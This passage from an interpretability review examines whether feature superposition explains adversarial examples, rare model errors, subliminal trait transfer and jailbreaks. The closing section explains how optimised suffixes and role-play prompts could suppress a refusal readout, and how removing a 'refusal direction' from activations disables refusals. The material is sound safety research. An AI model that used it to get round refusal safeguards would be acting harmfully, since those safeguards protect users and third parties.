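A robust network may also just hold fewer features. Elimadi found that adversarial training made toy networks discard weak features, which an attacker could easily erase or fake. If the robust versions of ResNet-18 also discarded weak features, SAEs would have less to reconstruct. Features per dimension would be lower, as Gorton and Lewis infer, but the robustness could come from losing fragile features rather than from reduced interference among the rest.

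Another reason for caution comes from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random copies' activations about as well as the trained models', and the features received similar automated interpretability ratings. One possible reason is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves that structure. But features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one word or a few.

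So an average SAE score can reflect the data and the network's design as well as what the network has learned. The ResNet-18 comparison still shows a difference between trained networks of one design, but the cause of that difference is hard to identify. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that untested confounds limit what can be inferred from this proxy about feature counts or interference.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues tried a more careful gauge and got mixed results. They calculated the share pᵢ of an SAE's total activation that belongs to each entry i, and defined the effective number of features as

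F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 4 when four entries have equal shares, but about 2.6 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, so features that are rarely or weakly active count for less. In toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

They then measured the effective number of features in networks with different amounts of adversarial training. On two-class tasks, the training raised this number by up to a factor of two. On ten-class tasks, it lowered the number by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the early layers. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later layers gained many.

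These results contradict the prediction that becoming more robust always means less superposition. They don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues would expect superposition to fall when a task is that hard for a network of that size. A higher F also doesn't prove that interference has grown, because F measures how evenly a network uses its features and doesn't measure the angles between them. In the toy experiments, some arrangements of features resisted attack better than others that had fewer features per dimension.

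### Fragile patterns in the data

The best-known rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) count any function of the input as a feature, whether or not a network gives it a direction. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every image, within a fixed limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. Non-robust features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, and an attacker could reverse that difference without anyone noticing.

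Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns such textures along with ears and tails. In this account, an attack on a cat photograph adds evidence for "dog" that people cannot see but that is valid in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues adversarially altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network classified it as another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the whole new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

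A harsher version gave each class a fixed wrong label, for example labeling every dog a frog. A network that learned from what people can see would call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The trained network got 43.7% right, so the attacks must have contained patterns that are useful on untouched photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with scores of 62.0% and 33.4%.

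Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training data. They built new images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and used them to train a new network in the ordinary way. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, changing the data alone gave real protection, but only against small attacks. Under an attack of 3 parts in 255, the new network classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a network given ordinary training on the original images. At 8 parts in 255, it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

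### The superposition reading

Gorton and Lewis propose instead that the mislabelled-image result occurs because an attack consists of interfering combinations of individually useful features, from which a new network can learn something valid. They don't develop this explanation in detail, but the pentagon of five features in a plane shows that the explanation is possible.

Suppose each feature stands for a class, and an attacker pushes inputs from all the other classes towards class 2. Averaged over the starting classes, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with v₂. This overlap is 1 for feature 2, 0.31 for features 1 and 3, and −0.81 for features 4 and 5. Most of the total change is to the other classes' features, but the largest single change is to feature 2.

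We can relabel these inputs as class 2, do the same for the other four classes, and build a new classifier that scores an input by its dot product with each class's average change. A clean input with only feature 2 active scores 1 for class 2, 0.31 for classes 1 and 3, and −0.81 for classes 4 and 5, so the new classifier labels it correctly. The same holds for the other four classes. The new classifier has learned the original network's readouts, even though every input it learned from had the wrong label.

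The experiment is therefore consistent with both explanations, though it does rule out the idea that attacks are meaningless noise. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the two explanations are complementary, because the same pattern could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that determine the network's answer, and fragile if it interferes with them.

### What would separate the explanations

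One test would be to prevent the attacker from using any real evidence for the target. If attacks depended entirely on that evidence, they would then fail. In the pentagon, moving an input from class 1 to class 2 takes a change of length 0.37. If the attacker cannot change feature 2, a change of length 0.40 is still enough, because the unrelated features account for most of the effect. But a new classifier trained on these attacks would learn nothing useful. It would give a clean input with only feature 2 active a score of 0 for class 2 and 0.31 for classes 1 and 3.

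Crawford and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs, following an earlier one by Preetum Nakkiran. They modified PGD to fool one network without changing the answers of four others trained in the same way from different starting weights. This discourages the attack from adding any pattern that the other networks recognise. With a budget of 16 parts in 255, the restricted attacks still reached their target on 98% of images. Networks trained on the attacked images scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing.

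Attacks can therefore fool a network without exploiting useful patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote. Crawford and colleagues call these attacks "adversarial bugs", meaning that they exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Interference could produce such weaknesses, since networks that arrange their features differently should be vulnerable to different attacks, but any other quirk of a single network could produce them too.

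They also measured how common these bugs are among ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, counting an attack as a bug if it moved the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. Bugs made up 64% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. With larger budgets, PGD nearly always finds patterns that separately trained networks share. Interference could explain those larger attacks only if the networks also have the same overlaps between features. The last layers of the ViTs did, but nobody has established this for earlier layers.

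The bugs are a promising place to look for interference because one training method already reduces them selectively. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep working when its weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1 part in 255 from 64% to 28%, while the average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at a length of 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61. If interference causes the bugs, sharpness-aware minimisation should also reduce harmful overlaps, which researchers could test.

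Another approach is to keep the data fixed and vary the overlap. Robust accuracy should rise as overlap falls if overlap explains the vulnerability, but barely change if the data alone explain it. The bottlenecked ViTs are the closest to this experiment, and their robust accuracy barely changed. This favours the explanation based on data alone, at least for the last layer.

### Low-rank weights

Another rival explanation is that a layer can strongly amplify changes in certain directions. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, all equal to 1. A change of length e then leaves the layer with length e, whatever its direction. If training instead concentrates the same sum of squares equally in only four directions, each has a singular value of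 5. An attacker who finds one of these directions can turn a change of length e into one of length 5e.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that networks that are easy to compress are easy to attack because they rely on a few very sensitive neurons or directions. Engineers like such networks because they can delete the rest with little loss of accuracy. The argument does not depend on what the directions represent, or on whether a network holds more features than dimensions.

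Barsbey and colleagues added training penalties that concentrate a network's weights and measured the effect on adversarial robustness. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they held the overall size of the weights constant. As the weights became more concentrated, accuracy under attack fell sharply, the attacks lined up more closely with the most amplified directions, and the changes they caused inside the network grew relative to the original activation. Robustness also fell in ResNet-18, a ViT and CLIP, and the effect persisted under adversarial training. To check that the networks were not just getting worse in general, the researchers also measured robust accuracy as a fraction of clean accuracy, which fell too.

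Concentrated weights also made networks vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one fixed change fools the network on many different images. This is a further sign that the networks were sensitive to some directions on every input. Scaling up all the weights equally made networks easier to attack one image at a time, but did not make them vulnerable to universal adversarial examples.

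The low-rank account overlaps heavily with the interference account. If n feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly in m dimensions, the matrix that holds them has m singular values, each equal to √(n/m). This is also the factor by which interference could enlarge an attack on a single readout, so in this case the two accounts describe the same amplification. The weight-decay experiment fits both accounts too, since the penalty both reduced the number of dimensions in use and made the overlaps more important.

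Stevinson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the low-rank study, reply that networks of equal rank can be vulnerable to different attacks. In their example, classes 1 and 2 are at right angles, and class 3 lies either midway between them (layout A) or along (1, −1)/√2 (layout B). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 uses class 3 only in layout B.

The same two layouts show that rank alone does not determine how easily an attack succeeds. Both have singular values √2 and 1, so under the low-rank account they should be equally sensitive. Yet when only class 2 is present, at strength 1, the smallest change that alters the network's answer has length 0.36 in layout A and 0.50 in layout B. Class 2 is still the strongest after either change, so the correct answer remains the same. The lengths differ because class 2 has a close neighbour in layout A and none in layout B.

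The arrangement of features can therefore affect robustness even when the singular values are the same. In real image classifiers, however, the low-rank account has more direct support, because Barsbey and colleagues changed the property they consider responsible and accuracy under attack fell. Their penalties may also have changed the overlaps between features, which they did not measure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to rearrange a trained classifier's features without altering its singular values, then measure how many attacks it withstands.

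## Rare errors on ordinary inputs

Without an attacker, interference can cause an error only if a harmful combination of features occurs naturally. Training removes most of the errors that common combinations would cause. If interference explains mistakes on ordinary inputs, those mistakes should therefore mostly involve combinations that are too rare for training to correct but common enough for users to run into.

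### Why training tolerates rare clashes

Suppose two overlapping features in a language model are each active on one token in 1,000, independently of each other. Both are then active on one token in a million.

Training minimises the average loss. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the loss rises by 5 nats whenever the two features occur together. The right token then gets less than a hundredth of the probability it would otherwise have had. If this happens on one token in a million, it raises the average loss by only five millionths of a nat.

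Moving the two directions apart would prevent the clash, but in a crowded layer it would also push them closer to other features. Predictions would then be slightly worse whenever either feature is active, which happens on about 2,000 tokens in every million. The change would increase the average loss if it added more than 0.0025 nats to the loss on each of those tokens, equivalent to lowering the right token's probability by a quarter of one percent of its value. Minimising the average loss can therefore favour a serious failure on a rare combination over slightly worse predictions on common inputs.

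The failure would still reach users, because a billion tokens of use contain about 1,000 meetings of these two features.

A model with a million features also has about 500 billion possible pairs of features. If 100 features are active on each token, about 5,000 of those pairs are active together. If one pair in a billion interfered badly enough to change the output, there would be 500 harmful pairs, and the model would make such an error about once in 200,000 tokens. Nobody has measured the real share of harmful pairs, so this calculation shows that rare interference can survive training, but not how common it is.

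Real features are not independent. Features for knitting and for tax law probably occur together less often than chance would suggest, which puts even less pressure on the network to keep them apart during training. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) tested an extreme case, a toy network with two sets of 100 features in which features from different sets were never active together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. Such a connection does no harm in training, but it could erase a feature if features from both sets were active together.

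The angle between two features is therefore not enough to tell how much harm their overlap does. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes this point about most existing measures, which depend only on the feature directions, and combines the directions with statistics on how active the concepts are.

### Interference weights

Researchers can find how strongly one feature affects another in a later layer by multiplying the weight matrices on the path between them. The result is a table of virtual weights, one for each pair of features. The network stores only the smaller matrices that produce this table, so it cannot set each entry separately. Some entries, called interference weights, exist only because features share dimensions, and are useless or harmful.

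Olah and colleagues illustrated unwanted connections between features with the network from the 2022 toy experiment, which has to copy each feature to its own output. The ideal table of connections has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. When the features are arranged in a pentagon, each has four unwanted connections, two of 0.31 and two of −0.81.

They then trained two networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The intended connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The one-layer language model in "Towards Monosemanticity" had shown a similar pattern, which suggests that trained language models have interference weights too.

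A size cut-off can cleanly remove interference weights only if they are smaller than the intended weights. When Olah and colleagues gave a network a more complicated set of connections to learn, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers described all these results as very preliminary.

They also considered two ways to define an interference weight. One compares each weight with the weight that a network large enough to avoid superposition would have learned. The other removes the weight and checks whether the loss gets worse. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applied the second definition to a close copy of the toy model and ranked its virtual weights by importance. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some of the lower-ranked weights were increasing the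 loss.

### A vote for "utions"

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues reported interference weights in a small trained language model with one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP neurons with features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights.

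The paper's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. When the text so far ends in "IN", the model correctly predicts that "E" comes next. It adds up scores from three paths: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but "E" has the highest total because all three paths score it fairly highly.

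The position accounts for part of the direct path's effect on the prediction. The token "IN" by itself has its largest weight on "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make the predictions worse, because any probability it adds to "utions" comes from other tokens. If the model had a separate adjustable weight for every pair of tokens, nothing in the training text would have pushed this one up.

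The vote could be a chance result of fitting 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions. It could also be a side effect of a useful rule. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model may handle tokens in groups, such as languages or parts of speech. A rule that helps with most word fragments might then add a vote for "utions" after a fragment where it makes no sense.

### How much harm the weights do

Turner and colleagues measured each weight's *effectiveness* and *helpfulness*, because a large weight does not necessarily have a large effect. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

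For a weight w that adds directly to the score of an output token, they estimate effectiveness as

½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is how active the weight's source is and p is the probability of the output token. If other votes keep p close to zero, even a large weight has almost no effect.

Suppose w is 2 and the other votes keep the probability of "utions" down to one in a million, even with this weight included. Removing the weight would lower the loss by less than a millionth of a nat. But in some unusual context the other votes alone might give "utions" a probability of 10%, and the weight would raise this to 45%. A weight that barely affects the training loss could therefore still cause a visible error.

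In the actual model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second.

A feature's largest weights sometimes matched what it detected. One feature detected Chinese text, and its largest weights were for pieces of Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a feature for the ends of European words, especially French ones, were for pieces of Arabic script. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats. Removing the least effective 70% of its weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

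Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. Slightly less than half were helpful on average and about 40% were harmful, although many effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about a thirteenth of the total benefit, and the most effective weights were all helpful. This fits the calculation about rare clashes, because training corrected the weights that mattered most and left many others uncorrected.

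These results show noise in the loss, but Turner and colleagues do not report a case in which an interference weight made the model choose a wrong token. The other paths mostly outweigh the harmful weights, and in the main example the model gave the right answer. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens, so a better-trained model of the same size might have fewer such weights.

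Larger models may have many more weights that cause rare errors. The same team at Anthropic had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Training would have done little to correct those weights. But measuring the helpfulness of every weight took too much computation even in the one-layer model, so nobody knows how many of them would do harm if their features were active together.

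### Predicting errors from overlaps

If interference causes errors, measuring how much the representations of concepts overlap should help predict which combinations a model will get wrong. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method they call Adversarial Concept Search, which measures each concept separately and predicts which combinations will be hard before the model has seen them together. Despite its name, the method does not alter any inputs.

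Their interference score for a set of n directions is

CI = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over every j other than i

where aᵢ is the direction that represents concept i. For two concepts, this is half the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. The score is 0 if they are at right angles, 0.25 if they are 60° apart and 0.5 if they point the same way.

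They started with SCAN, an artificial language in which commands such as "jump twice" stand for sequences of actions. They trained small transformers on 4% to 80% of the possible commands, then tested them on new ones. To represent a concept such as "jump", they averaged the model's activations at that word across many commands.

They also tested full-sized language models on two-hop questions. For example, "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" requires knowing who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They kept only cases in which the model answered both parts correctly, so that an error would reflect a failure to combine the facts, not a missing fact.

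In a third set of tests, Lu and colleagues asked models for facts in ten languages other than English. They took the representation of each fact from an English prompt, and represented each language by the main directions along which the model's activations varied in ordinary text. This let them predict, without translating the questions, which facts a model would fail to recall in a language such as Dutch.

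The table gives some of their results. The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well CI ranks errors ahead of correct answers. A random ranking would score about the same as the error rate, and a perfect one would score 1.

| Model and task | Error rate | Ranking score | Correlation of CI with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 | −0.283 |
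| SCAN, 64 dimensions, 16% of commands | 0.015 | 0.076 | −0.139 |
| Two-hop questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| Two-hop questions, OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 | −0.288 |
| Facts in Chinese, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.587 | 0.650 | −0.081 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 | not reported |

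Lu and colleagues also sorted the two-hop questions by CI, divided them into bins and compared the bins' average accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between CI and accuracy was −0.855 across bins. It was only −0.210 across individual questions, because averaging over a bin evens out most other differences in difficulty. CI is therefore useful for finding groups of difficult questions, but it predicts single answers poorly, explaining only about 4% of the variation in whether the model answers a given question correctly.

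Most of these errors are also common. Llama-3.2-3B failed 78% of the two-hop questions even though it knew both facts. The closest match to a rare error comes from the SCAN network with 64 dimensions, which got only 1.5% of new commands wrong. Its ranking score was about five times chance. But in a similar network with 32 dimensions and an error rate of 1.7%, the score was only about one and a half times chance.

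CI predicted errors better than chance in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B and in 19 of 20 tests with two other models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen was trained on so much Chinese that it can recall some facts in Chinese without going through an English representation. The angle between the English fact and the Chinese language would then not matter. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

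### Does the overlap cause the errors?

Similar representations could accompany difficulty without causing it. A model that has learned little about two concepts might represent both vaguely, and therefore similarly, and also combine them poorly. In SCAN, the networks that had seen the fewest commands grouped their concepts by type and failed more often.

Lu and colleagues checked several explanations of this kind in SCAN, where they had access to all the training data. They compared commands only within the same network, so the link between CI and errors could not be due to some networks being weaker than others. They also compared commands with the same number of concepts, since long commands are usually harder. CI still generally predicted errors, though less well for commands with only two concepts. Many of those errors came from confusing operators, such as jumping three times in response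 to "jump twice".

Lu and colleagues also tested whether CI reflects how often the concepts appeared in training. In 11 of 13 cases, CI correlated more strongly with correctness than did the concepts' average frequency or how often they appeared together. In the 12-dimensional network trained on 4% of commands, the correlations were −0.28 for CI, −0.11 for average frequency and −0.14 for appearing together.

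The signs of the first two are surprising. If training mainly corrects interference between concepts that often occur together, commands made of such concepts should be easier, but they were slightly harder. Command length may explain this, because long commands tend to contain common linking words. Still, the results do not support the prediction that errors concentrate on rare pairs.

The most informative control used 75 networks that differed only in their random seeds. If the training data determined which commands were hard, one network's CI scores should predict another network's errors as well as that network's own scores do. On average, a network's own scores predicted its errors better than about 55% of the other networks' scores did, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant, so CI contains some information about the individual network. But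 the difference was small, which suggests that most of what CI predicts comes from something the networks share, such as the data or the task.

Nobody has run similar controls on full-sized language models, whose training data is mostly unavailable or too large to count. A model's representation of a little-known author might be poorly separated, and the model might also make more errors about that author. Restricting the test to facts the model can recall reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model can recall some facts much more reliably than others.

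The result for two-hop questions also depends on how Lu and colleagues processed the activations. Questions of the same type had similar activations, so they subtracted the average for each type before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B changed from −0.210 to +0.178. The adjustment was reasonable because higher CI went with lower accuracy within question types even before it, but differences between types hid the pattern. Still, the reversal shows that raw angles between activations cannot predict errors by themselves.

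CI also measures only the angles between representations, and Garg and colleagues showed that later layers may still read overlapping representations exactly. Some overlap is also helpful. In OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the questions with the highest CI scores were not the hardest, and Lu and colleagues think the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues described may be the reason. A stronger test would be to move two representations apart inside a model, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the errors disappear.

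### Lists and mixed-up objects

An earlier study, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), came closer to such a test. It gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, a list of objects followed by the same list in a different order with one object missing. The model had to name the missing object. Its accuracy fell as the list grew and also depended on the missing object's position in the list.

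The researchers traced part of the problem to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Some heads send a signal through the residual stream that steers a later head away from copying certain objects. The main part of this signal occupies only three of the stream's 768 dimensions. When the researchers varied this part, each region of the three-dimensional space made the later head attend to a different position in the list. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

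Crowding cannot explain the errors on short lists, although the overall pattern looks like interference in a crowded space. With three objects, the model was right only 64% of the time despite having plenty of room. Accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers set the signal to the region for the correct object, so the model had room to represent the answer but often failed to use it. It also strongly tended to name the last object, whether or not that was correct. With eight objects, the same intervention raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four.

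On long lists, neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart because the space has to distinguish so many of them. This is a different problem from the false readings in the toy models, though both come from having too few dimensions. Reducing the overlap between different features' directions would not necessarily make the positions easier to distinguish.

Models that process both images and text can also attach a property to the wrong object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) suggests that shared neurons may be responsible. If one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", a model might mistake a red circle for a green square. But features can share neurons without their directions overlapping, and a model could represent every colour and shape perfectly and still match them to the wrong objects.

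### Entangled output tokens

Another proposed case is subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. In the best-known example, a "teacher" model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls.

In 2025, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that overlapping output directions explain how a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls from numbers the teacher wrote. A model has many more tokens than dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" may also slightly raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". The teacher would then write "087" a little more often, and learning to write "087" would make the student more likely to say "owl".

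Researchers found that telling a model to love a number could have a similar effect. When they told Qwen-2.5 7B to love the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. The numbers linked to an animal also tended to appear more often in data written by a teacher that loved that animal. When they prevented a teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens could not account for the whole effect.

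Later studies cast doubt on how much the overlaps explain. In *was it owl a dream 1*, a small experiment that its author calls inconclusive, telling a model to love an animal steadily raised the score of that animal's name from layer to layer but hardly changed the scores of the supposedly linked numbers. The author suggests that these numbers might just be the highest values in a noisy distribution, since a test of about a thousand numbers will turn up some that seem linked to owls by chance.

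In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) measured how well the similarity between the output directions of an animal and a number correlated with how strongly the number promoted the animal, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The average correlation was only 0.19 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits, showed no positive link between how strongly an animal promoted a number and how strongly that number promoted the animal. A link appeared when Velmurugan averaged the scores over digits, but it came from differences in the length of the numbers.

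The best evidence that overlap matters comes from an experiment that removed it. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students to match a teacher that favoured a particular name, but left that name out of the training loss. The students' average probability for the name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier value. Making the name's output direction perpendicular to those of its neighbours almost eliminated the effect, while random changes of the same size left it intact.

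This shows that overlapping directions can carry an unintended effect in a real language model. But the neighbours were often related to the name in meaning, so the overlap may mostly reflect useful similarity rather than interference between unrelated features. Madl also found that a tendency to agree with the user passed to student models mainly through the inner layers and did not depend on overlapping output tokens.

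In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, the method researchers usually use to train the student. LoRA trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was of moderate size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training and 13% with an empty prompt. The output directions were the same in both cases, so their overlap cannot explain the difference.

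## Jailbreaks and language-model safety

Overlapping directions can have unintended effects in a language model, such as a slight preference for owls. A jailbreak needs a bigger effect because it has to stop a refusal that the model's developers deliberately trained. Researchers have found directions that control refusal and shown that attacks weaken them. But no published experiment appears to have varied superposition in a language model and measured how often jailbreaks succeed.

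### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model refuses whenever the readout of a refusal feature is above 0.5, and a harmful request activates that feature at strength 1. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. If an attacker adds text that activates 32 unrelated features at full strength, and each overlaps with the refusal feature by −0.016, the readout drops to about 0.49 and the model no longer refuses. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the same number of features would typically change the readout by only 0.09.

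A computer search could find text whose overlaps mostly have the right sign. The features it activates would not need to be related, so the text might well look like nonsense. This fits the meaningless strings, called adversarial suffixes, that automated attacks add to the end of a request.

Role-play and persuasion jailbreaks do not require interference between features. Violence in a novel calls for a different response than a request for instructions, so training may cause a "fiction" feature to lower the refusal readout. This connection is useful on ordinary text, but a prompt can exploit it even if the fiction and refusal directions are perpendicular.

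If the hypothesis is correct, removing the overlaps between refusal features and unrelated ones should make optimised-string jailbreaks less effective but leave role-play jailbreaks about as effective as before.

The interference hypothesis also predicts that a jailbreak string made for one harmful request will often work on others, because the requests share a refusal feature. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 strings on a small Gemma 2 model. Each was optimised for a single request, but most worked on at least 2% of 741 requests. This is weak evidence for interference, since any attack that suppresses a shared refusal mechanism should generalise in the same way.

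### What a string of tokens can reach

An attacker can change every pixel of an image classifier's input by a tiny amount, but attacking a language model through its prompt means replacing whole tokens, each of which enters the model as a fixed vector. Llama 3 8B's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² strings of 20 tokens, but each string produces one particular set of activations, so the attacker cannot adjust the activations freely.

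A rough calculation shows how much less control an attacker has when choosing tokens than when editing activations directly. If the vectors for 128,000 tokens pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best single token would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the direction the attacker wanted. Averaging the vectors of the 20 best tokens would raise the cosine to about 0.26, while editing the activations directly would raise it to 1.

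Each position in the text has its own residual stream, so features at different positions cannot interfere until attention moves them to the same position. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it reads. Adding more tokens can therefore align this average more closely with the direction the attacker wants, but the average's component in that direction cannot exceed that of the best single vector. Other heads and later layers may amplify this component, so these limits do not rule out an attack.

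In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley identify attention as a major obstacle to attacking transformers through feature interference. They first built a classifier of handwritten digits that compressed its features into two dimensions. It classified an image combining parts of a 3 and a 0 as a 5, because the direction for 5 lay between the directions for 3 and 0. That classifier processes the whole image at once, but in a transformer an attacker would have to make attention gather an unusual combination of features, and Wilkinson and Anley do not know how an attacker could do that.

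Wilkinson and Anley also measured overlaps between about 65,000 SAE features from a Gemma 2 model. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. They concluded that any four of a feature's 27 closest neighbours could together imitate it. But for random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, the largest overlap would be only about 0.1. Much of the measured overlap therefore probably comes from features with related meanings, a possibility they leave open. Text that activated four features closely related to a dangerous concept would probably look dangerous too.

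### Directions that control refusal

Much of the research on refusal builds on a 2024 result from Arditi and colleagues. They found that a single direction in activation space controls whether a chat model refuses, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Removing that direction from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

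The usual way to find this direction is to average a model's activations over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones and subtract the second average from the first. If r is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation vector, then removing and adding the direction give

x′ = x − (x·r)r and x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength of the addition. These interventions show that researchers can weaken refusal, but not that interference does so. Someone who can edit activations can change the refusal direction itself and does not need any other feature to overlap with it.

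*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that successful jailbreaks changed the activations of refusal features, while failed ones hardly did. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes worked on more requests when they pushed activations further from the refusal direction. Interference would produce both results, but so would anything else that suppresses refusal.

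The study of suffixes also found that strings worked on more requests when they shifted activations further at right angles to the refusal direction. Such a shift cannot change a readout along that direction, but interference would cause one as a side effect. In the example with 32 features, the refusal readout falls by 0.5 while the activation moves by about 5.7 in other directions. The shift could also mean that the strings disrupt something other than refusal.

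Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that control it. They found cones in which every direction controls refusal. Each cone consists of a set of perpendicular directions and all their combinations with non-negative weights. They also found that removing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers process the activations nonlinearly. Measuring angles may therefore miss some of the ways other features disturb refusal.

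In one experiment, removing the usual refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, which may be a sign of interference. Removing a direction trained to have few side effects lowered the score only to 56.7. If another feature has an overlap of c with the refusal direction, removing that direction also removes a fraction c² of the feature's readout, or 9% for an overlap of 0.3. Overlap could therefore explain the lower scores. But the refusal direction might also help the model avoid false answers, in which case the loss would not be due to interference.

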